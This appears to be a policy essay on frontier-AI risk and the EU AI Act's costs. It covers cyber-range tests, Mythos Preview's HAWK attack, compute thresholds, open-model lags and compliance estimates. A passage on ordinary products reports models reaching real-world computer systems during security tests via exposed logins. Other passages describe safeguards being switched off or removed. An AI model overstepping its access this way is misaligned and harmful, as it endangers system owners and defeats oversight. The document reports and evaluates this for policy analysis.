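The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

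AISI then built harder ranges with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

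Although 12 runs is a small sample, the model succeeded in all of them, which is good evidence that it solves this range more than three quarters of the time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of 12 successes in a row is p^12, which is below 0.05 when p is below about 0.78.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still took them seriously. The summary of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from the same day, says that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

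The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This also suggests that the risk is concentrated in a few advanced models. But failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than seeing a model complete a simulated attack, and nobody can safely run the equivalent test in biology.

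Some of the most worrying abilities are in models that the public can't use. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and said they had reported the findings to the US government. Both plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

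An unreleased model is not a deployed system, so the statement doesn't contradict the claim that most deployed AI is low-risk. But it shows that counting only the products in use can leave out a large part of the risk from AI.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic had published a detailed example in July involving HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a mathematical method for checking that a website or message is authentic. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition to find schemes that would remain secure against quantum computers, which could break most of those in use today. An international team that included Leiden University researchers developed it (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026).

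HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, reading earlier research and running experiments. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher who supervised them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised them on organising the work.

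The usual measure of such an attack is the number of steps it needs. For the smallest version of HAWK, that number fell from 2^64 to 2^38:

2^64 ÷ 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million

The attack therefore takes about one 67-millionth of the work that experts had expected. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they are weaker than their designers intended. HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original strength, which would remove much of its appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026).

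Nobody was harmed, because no product used HAWK. The competition exists to find flaws before a scheme goes into use, and researchers had already broken an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. The new development was how little specialist knowledge the supervisor needed. A government could easily afford the $100,000, though that is a lot for a petty criminal.

The case is good evidence that a frontier model can do expert work in a dangerous field. Anthropic adds that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. The case is weaker evidence that only a frontier model could have done this, because Anthropic gives no result for a cheaper model on the same problem.

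Checking the results can also take longer than finding them. In the same project, Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the result was right. An attacker can try a method to see whether it works, but the people responsible for a standard have to understand what is wrong with the standard.

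### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers who want to single out frontier models usually identify them by training compute, the number of floating point operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and it doesn't depend on which tests a regulator chooses.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

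California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times as high. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Epoch AI, a research group, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's threshold. Its count is undated and probably too low for December 2026. Many companies don't disclose training compute, so Epoch AI estimates some figures from hardware or test results. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the Centre for the Governance of AI forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. For California's higher threshold, Epoch AI projects an increase from a few models in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and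 warns that such a threshold could become hard to operate.

The thresholds are also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score and lists it beside estimates of training compute:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes |
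| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No |

Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was trained with just over a quarter of GPT-4's compute but scored 22 points higher, nearly three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Grok 4 was trained with about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored about the same. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the overall pattern.

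Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute threshold covers older models that are no longer dangerous by current standards and misses newer ones that may be. The European Commission can correct both errors case by case, but this helps only if officials test models below the threshold, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

### How far open models trail the frontier

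Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, change and copy it. The most capable models have generally been closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. Defenders therefore have as much time to prepare as an open model takes to match a closed one.

Four measurements from 2026 give similar answers:

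| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | 3 months |

The most detailed of them is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short tasks and on cyber ranges. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, one of the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found for most of 2025.

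The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking ability of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with a lag of a few months, because models are improving so quickly.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a somewhat larger gap for the newer GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that result in *The Epoch Brief* in late October.

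Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published it on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. A gap measured this way depends on the date of measurement, since it grows by a day every day and shrinks suddenly when a better open model is released.

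All four measurements compare models that people other than their developers could test or use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between open models and the best models in existence is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

A steady gap in the past also doesn't guarantee one in the future. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI had ranked GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved AISI's hardest range, by 23 October. If open models do repeat the jump, a gap of four to seven months would put one of similar ability on the internet by late May 2027.

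Developers of closed models can monitor use, ban accounts and withdraw a model. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do none of this, and users can remove its built-in safeguards. Closed models are misused too, but monitoring lets developers catch some of it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analysed 832 of the accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, all for malicious cyber activity.

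### Cyberattacks with cheap models

Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that attacks with older or cheaper models matter too, not only those with frontier models. In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders for some time. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) observed that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since an official warning in June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

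Two months later, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-driven attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said that people using automated hacking tools had attacked organisations in several sectors since September. Security firms originally designed such tools to test their clients' defences. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of these tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or access to models from illegal resellers.

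The NCSC also wrote that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would lack. But AI works faster, searches more thoroughly, costs little and can run without breaks. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though this could change if someone designs stealthier tools.

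AISI's figures show how low the cost can be. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, and the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly worse on the long simulated attack. But a weaker model can do more harm in total if criminals can afford to use it far more often. Suppose that an expensive model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts and a cheap one in 1 percent, at the two prices above. For $12,500:

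expensive model: 1,000 attempts × 0.10 = 100 successes

cheap model: 44,643 attempts × 0.01 ≈ 446 successes

The success rates are invented, and real criminals have other costs, but the example shows why a more capable model does not necessarily have higher expected harm.

The NCSC's report is strong evidence against treating everything behind the frontier as safe. It is weaker evidence against the claim about catastrophes, because it describes familiar attacks on poorly defended organisations, not large-scale devastation. The report also doesn't specify how many attackers used open models and how many bought illegal access to closed models, which may have been much closer to the frontier.

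Someone who wants to concentrate on frontier models could reply that today's cheap models have abilities that were at the frontier about half a year ago, so the attacks show that scrutiny of frontier models should start earlier. This is reasonable, but it changes the argument for that scrutiny. Scrutiny would then mainly give hospitals, councils and small firms time to improve their defences, and its value would depend on whether they did so.

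The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones yet. The article also covers the dispute about openness. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during an attack, and that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that extortion gangs can change tactics in a week but hospitals cannot.

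### Specialised biological models

A model can also be dangerous without being at the frontier of general ability. Scientists train specialised models on data about proteins or genes and use them to develop medicines, among other things. Such a model can't hold a conversation or write a business letter. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, not general AI, to develop a new biological weapon.

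That is an opinion piece and contains no measurements, but some evidence supports its concern. Bengio and colleagues cite an assessment that found high potential for misuse in 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools. More than 60 percent of those were fully open source. In a separate survey of 375 biological tools, only 3 percent had any safeguards. The misuse ratings are experts' judgements of what someone could do with a tool, not observations of harm.

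The best evidence on the other side concerns the work that remains after a model has answered. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to do a series of biological tasks. About 5 percent of those with access to language models completed the core series, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models were general chatbots from 2025, much weaker than today's. But the result suggests that a lack of practical skill is a serious obstacle, and a specialised model that only produces designs does not supply that skill.

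This obstacle protects the public mainly from novices. Transformer's example is an expert who already has the practical skill and might lack only the design. Few people have both the training and the wish to cause mass death, so such an attack is unlikely, but the harm could be enormous. As with other rare disasters, the fact that none has happened yet is only weak evidence about the risk.

Compute thresholds are badly suited to biological models. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. The AI Act's threshold also applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover models that handle only proteins. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President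 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Ordinary products that run on frontier models

The division between weak deployed AI and frontier AI is also breaking down because ordinary products can run on frontier models. A shop's customer service chatbot would normally fall into the AI Act's transparency class. If the shop buys access to one of the best models, the chatbot answers questions about late parcels using a model that might also be able to break into a company network. That chatbot belongs to both of the groups that the argument treats as separate.

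Sharing a model also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose 1,000 products each run on a separate model, and each model has a 1 percent chance per year of developing a serious fault. On average, 10 products will fail each year, and a year with more than 25 failures will be extremely rare. Now suppose all 1,000 products run on one model with the same 1 percent chance. The average is still 10 failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 none fail, and in the other year all 1,000 do.

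The expected number of failures is the same in both arrangements, but the second is more dangerous if society can cope with 10 failures at a time but not 1,000. It also looks safer for longer, because there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without a failure. However, the developer can repair all 1,000 products at once, and a large developer probably spends more on finding faults than 1,000 small ones would.

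Defenders of the original argument can reply that a product's permissions and setting limit what it can do, however capable its model is. Suppose the shop's chatbot wrongly approves a refund in one of every 1,000 conversations and has a million conversations a year. If the shop caps refunds at €50, it can lose at most:

1,000 × €50 = €50,000 a year

If the chatbot can issue refunds of any size and the average mistake costs €5,000, the loss is €5 million. The model is the same in both cases. A chatbot that can only display text can't issue a refund, though it can still mislead a customer. The developer's safeguards limit the product further, so AISI's results with the safeguards off don't describe the shop's chatbot.

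This reply is right about most ordinary products, but limits can fail. Martin reported in September 2026 that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world computer systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as using exposed login details. Those models were taking part in hacking tests, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a customer service chatbot would do the same. But the testers were specialists with good reason to set the limits carefully, and a shop that connects a chatbot to its payment system will usually have less expertise.

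## Cost estimates and the design of proportionate rules

It costs money to test an AI system, document it and have someone supervise it. A rule is proportionate only if the harm it prevents justifies these costs, so regulators need to estimate both the costs and the risk. The EU has had an official estimate of the AI Act's costs since 2021, but it has no matching estimate of the harm the law will prevent.

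### The estimate from 2021

Officials at the European Commission worked out how many hours each requirement would take and multiplied them by an average wage. For one typical AI system, this gave a maximum cost to the seller of:

| Requirement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Total | €10,780 |

The officials assumed that companies would do about a third of the compliance work anyway, which left a cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system. They also assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop, and concluded that the rules would add 4 to 5 percent. Companies were expected to invest up to €65 billion in AI in the EU in 2025, so the estimated cost if every AI system had to comply was 4 to 5 percent of that, or about €3 billion. For high-risk systems alone, the officials took 5 to 15 percent of the €3 billion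 and rounded the result.

Some companies would also have to pay an outside body to check their documents, at €3,000 to €7,500 per product. Adding these checks gives the full comparison:

| | Rules for high-risk systems only | Rules for all AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | €100–500 million | About €3 billion |
| Outside checks | About €100 million | €1–3 billion |
| Total | €200–600 million | €4–6 billion |

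The difference in cost is a strong argument for targeting the rules, but much of it comes from the assumption that at most 15 percent of applications are high-risk. If the share were 25 percent, compliance would cost about €750 million, still only a quarter of the cost of covering all applications. The totals also depend on the investment forecast, which ranged from €30 billion to €65 billion. At the lower end, they would be less than half as large.

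The table leaves out human oversight because the organisations that use a system pay for it, not the company that sells it. Officials estimate that oversight costs each organisation €5,000 to €8,000 a year where a use requires it, or about a tenth of one full-time job. If 100 employers use the same recruitment software, their oversight could cost €500,000 to €800,000 a year in total, compared with a one-time cost of about €7,000 for the seller. Some of those employers would have paid someone to check the software anyway, but the customers of a popular product could still bear most of the cost.

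### Why a small firm could pay far more

Some sources put the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees, which is at least 30 times the Commission's estimate per system.

The two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated the extra cost of one system at an average company that already follows good practice. A firm's first-year bill can also include everything it has to set up from nothing. The 2021 assessment gives some idea of how much this adds. A company that had never properly tested its product for accuracy and robustness would pay another €10,733. Adding the full cost of the other requirements, the most expensive outside check and a year of human oversight gives:

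€10,780 + €10,733 + €7,500 + €7,764 = €36,777

This still leaves about €180,000 to €280,000 unexplained. Much of this is probably the cost of a quality management system, meaning the written procedures and responsibilities that a company uses to keep its products up to standard. The AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, but the Commission's list of costs doesn't include building it. Officials assumed that companies whose products need an outside check would already have such a system. That is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but a small firm that sells recruitment software may have to build one.

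Costs of this kind weigh most on firms with few products. If a quality management system costs €200,000 to set up, a firm with one high-risk product bears the full amount on that product, while a firm with ten bears €20,000 on each. The Commission's figure is therefore more useful for estimating the cost to Europe of one more AI system, and the higher figure is more useful for judging whether a small firm can afford to enter the market.

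### The newest official figures

The most recent official estimate appears to be in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied a proposal to simplify the law. It reuses the totals from 2021 and adds €68 million to €204 million a year if the high-risk rules start before the technical standards are ready. The standards are detailed instructions that companies can follow to show they comply.

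The extra cost comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. Asked how much more they would pay without standards, 20 percent expected an increase of over 80 percent, 13 percent expected 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. Officials put the average at 34 percent. That is the result if one uses the middle of each range, treats "over 80" as 80, and counts the companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase:

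0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 34

Leaving those companies out raises the average to about 57 percent and the extra cost to between €113 million and €340 million. These figures are still guesses based on very few answers. The survey had 44 respondents, and the exact percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so only 15 or 30 companies can have answered this question.

The same document shows that a small duty can be expensive when it applies to everyone. Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI have had to make sure their staff understand it well enough, even if the system is only a spam filter. The European Commission estimated the cost at up to €1,000 a year per company. For the roughly 222,750 companies using AI, the total is up to €223 million a year, slightly more than the low estimate for all the high-risk rules together.

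### Are the fixed classes based on risk?

A rule that applies to the wrong systems is disproportionate even if it costs little. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) supports matching rules to risk but argues that important parts of the AI Act fail to do this. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, supported the research, though Ebers describes the work as independent.

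Ebers mainly objects that lawmakers drew up a closed list of uses instead of assessing each system. A tool that finds duplicate entries in a dataset can fall under the list merely because of the field it is used in. Its provider may qualify for an exemption, but has to make and document the case for one. A robot that talks to elderly people in care may escape the high-risk class because it isn't a medical device, although it could affect their mental health. The duty to manage risks applies only to systems already in the high-risk class, so it can't reveal that a system outside the class belongs in it.

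Ebers also finds that the list was drawn up with too little evidence and without properly weighing benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a device's risk by showing that its benefits are greater. Ebers considers it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off, for example when a model whose reasoning nobody can follow makes better diagnoses than one that doctors can understand.

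However, a company can compare its product with a list in an afternoon, while a full, separate assessment of each system's harms and benefits might take weeks and give different results in different countries. A list can therefore be cheaper overall even if it is wrong in some cases. Ebers thinks guidelines, standards and updates to the list could correct most of the Act's faults, and does not propose abandoning it.

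### A method for weighing harm, benefit and burden

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, are more sympathetic to the law. They argue that its classes already reflect a balance between harms, benefits and burdens, even though lawmakers never wrote out the calculation. Their reading can be set out in five steps:

1. Rate how severely a system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Many rights have no price, so the rating can be a rank, such as low, medium or high.
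2. If the severity is above a threshold, estimate how probable the harm is.
3. Weigh this risk against the benefits of the system's purpose.
4. Compare how much each possible rule would reduce the risk with what it would cost companies and authorities.
5. Choose the lightest class that brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

The Act's ban on software that reads workers' emotions illustrates the third step. It has an exception for medical and safety purposes, which suggests that lawmakers considered benefits. This partly answers Ebers, but Gasiola and colleagues also note that neither the 2021 assessment nor the later guidelines contains a method for calculating risk. Their account explains how the classes could be justified, but it can't show that lawmakers put each use in the right one.

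Looking at severity first leads to different priorities from ranking systems by expected harm. Here are three invented systems:

| System | Severity of one harm | Harms expected per year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping chatbot | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Recruitment software | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Dam control software | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

An inspector who ranked these systems by expected harm would start with the chatbot and finish with the dam. With a severity threshold of 50, the inspector would examine the dam and the recruitment software but not the chatbot. The threshold protects against rare disasters, whose probability is hard to estimate, but it neglects small harms to very large numbers of people unless the inspector adds up those harms before rating their severity.

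Companies can exploit such choices, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million causes harm, and people have ten million conversations with it a year. The provider can truthfully report a risk of one in a million per conversation, even though the chatbot is almost certain to harm someone that year and will probably harm about ten people.

A provider could also collect very little data, find no harm and report a harm rate of zero. One remedy is to use the highest rate that the data can't rule out. By the rule of three, a provider with 300 trouble-free uses would have to assume a rate of 1 percent, while one with 30,000 could assume 0.01 percent. Providers would then have a reason to collect more evidence.

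### The argument that the duties are excessive

Ebers criticises the way the law sorts systems. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also considers the duties for high-risk systems excessive. Raposo points out in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the unfinished standards have to serve fields as different as health care, policing and education. A standard that works for one may mean little in another. Some products also need checks under several EU laws, and few organisations are qualified to do them all. Raposo argues that this complexity favours companies with plenty of lawyers, money and time, and may protect people's rights less well than simpler rules.

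These are good reasons to expect costs above the official estimate of €7,000. But Raposo doesn't estimate the costs or the harm prevented, so the argument is stronger against unclear duties than against strict ones.

Rules can also keep useful products off the market. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to what each child doesn't yet know. The entrepreneur planned to stay out of Europe, believing the product would soon be illegal there. The Act would actually class the software as high-risk, because it evaluates pupils, and would require checks and paperwork but not ban it. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a misunderstood rule can do as much harm as a strict one, since European children would go without the software either way.

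### The 2026 amendment

Lawmakers responded to the complaints about cost mainly by postponing the duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It delayed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices.

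The four classes and the existing bans remain. Most duties to tell people about AI still began on 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses. Providers of generative AI already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks to its output.

Some changes will remain after the delay ends. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before. This could remove part of the large first-year bill for a firm with 50 employees. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to guarantee a particular level. A new definition makes it clearer that AI does not become high-risk merely by being inside a regulated product. A feature that only adds convenience doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or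 property.

The amendment also clarifies a grace period that could matter more than the new dates. A company that sells a high-risk system before the rules start can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A firm could therefore avoid the rules by launching its recruitment software in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The exemption would end with the first major redesign, which for most AI products probably won't take long.

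The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that the standards and many national authorities were not ready, and that starting anyway could have greatly increased costs. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had argued more broadly for a pause "until we better understand the drawbacks" of the law (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026).

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli considers the missing standards a weaker reason for delay than the missing authorities. Standards are voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, but the law can't work without someone to enforce it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis with Amnesty International and other groups, objects that the deal "delays safeguards, weakens transparency and creates new loopholes". Raposo argues that the extra time only prolongs the uncertainty,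 because a company that is unsure which checks it needs may be just as unsure in 2027.

The case for some delay was reasonable, since a rule that nobody can enforce protects few people. But the European Commission's comparison was lopsided. It weighed savings of €68 million to €204 million a year against a delay in protecting people's rights, put no value on that delay, and concluded that it was proportionate. Waiting will also do little to clarify the drawbacks that Draghi mentioned. The Commission said that evidence on costs was scarce because most of the rules did not yet apply. Its wider review of the EU's digital laws is due in early 2027, according to the Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, before any company has had to follow the high-risk rules.

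### Oversight that loosens with experience

A regulator can learn more by allowing a risky use on a small scale and watching it closely. Suppose a health regulator lets an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and supervision changes as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What a doctor does | Error rate that a clean record would rule out |
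|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | Above 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Above 0.6% |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column applies the rule of three to all the patients so far. It assumes that the doctor reviews every case up to the 500th and notices every error. At first, the doctor can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient. Later reviews can only find mistakes afterwards, which is acceptable here because the short list of creams and gels limits how much harm a mistake can do.

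This could save doctors a lot of time. Suppose the AI treats 10,000 patients and each review takes five minutes. If doctors review the first 500 cases and then 20 a week for 50 weeks, they would do 1,500 reviews, which would take 125 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would take about 833 hours.

The stages depend on the number of patients, so supervision reflects the evidence only if officials slow down or stop when doctors find errors. A major update to the AI would also be a reason to return to the first stage. 500 patients are too few to reveal a serious reaction that affects one person in 10,000.

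The same approach would need changes for software that ranks job applicants. Although a doctor can often see from a single case that a prescription is wrong, a recruiter can't tell from one rejected application that the software rejects older people more often. Inspectors would have to compare results for whole groups at each stage, as researchers did with the American health software that used cost as a measure of illness.

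### Wrongly cleared and wrongly burdened systems

No way of sorting systems is free of mistakes. Regulators will clear some dangerous systems and burden some harmless ones, and the best rule depends on how much each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, H the harm that the duties would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the duties. The duties are worth imposing if:

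p × H > C

The table shows how likely danger must be before the duties are worthwhile. It uses the upper end of the Commission's cost per system and a round figure within the range for a firm with 50 employees.

| Harm prevented if the system is dangerous | Duties cost €7,000 | Duties cost €250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | 7% | Never worthwhile |
| €1 million | 0.7% | 25% |
| €10 million | 0.07% | 2.5% |

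If the duties cost €7,000, a regulator should impose them even on systems that are very unlikely to cause harm, provided the possible harm is large. If they cost €250,000, they make sense only when the harm is much greater or more probable. The dispute about costs therefore affects how broad the high-risk class should be. Making compliance cheaper, such as through clear standards and simpler paperwork for small firms, would let regulators include more of the doubtful cases.

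C should also include the benefits people lose if a company withdraws its product. For the tutoring software, the lost benefits could be far larger than the cost of the paperwork. In the Swedish breast screening trial, rules that blocked the AI would have left women with a method that found fewer cancers.

The two mistakes also differ in who notices them. A company knows when a rule costs it money and can complain, while a person harmed by a wrongly cleared system may never find out. When the European Commission asked for views on simplifying its digital laws in 2025, companies and business associations sent 63 percent of the 512 responses, and non-governmental organisations sent 9 percent. Officials who rely on complaints will therefore hear much more about wrongly burdened systems than about wrongly cleared ones.

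Requiring companies to register exempt AI systems makes wrongly exempted ones easier to find, at little cost. The Commission estimated that registration takes two and a half hours, or about €100 per company. It proposed dropping the duty, which it estimated would save up to €148,500 a year across the EU. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty but shortened the form, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". By the Commission's estimate, the register would cover its cost if authorities checked the entries and this helped them prevent €148,500 worth of harm a year.
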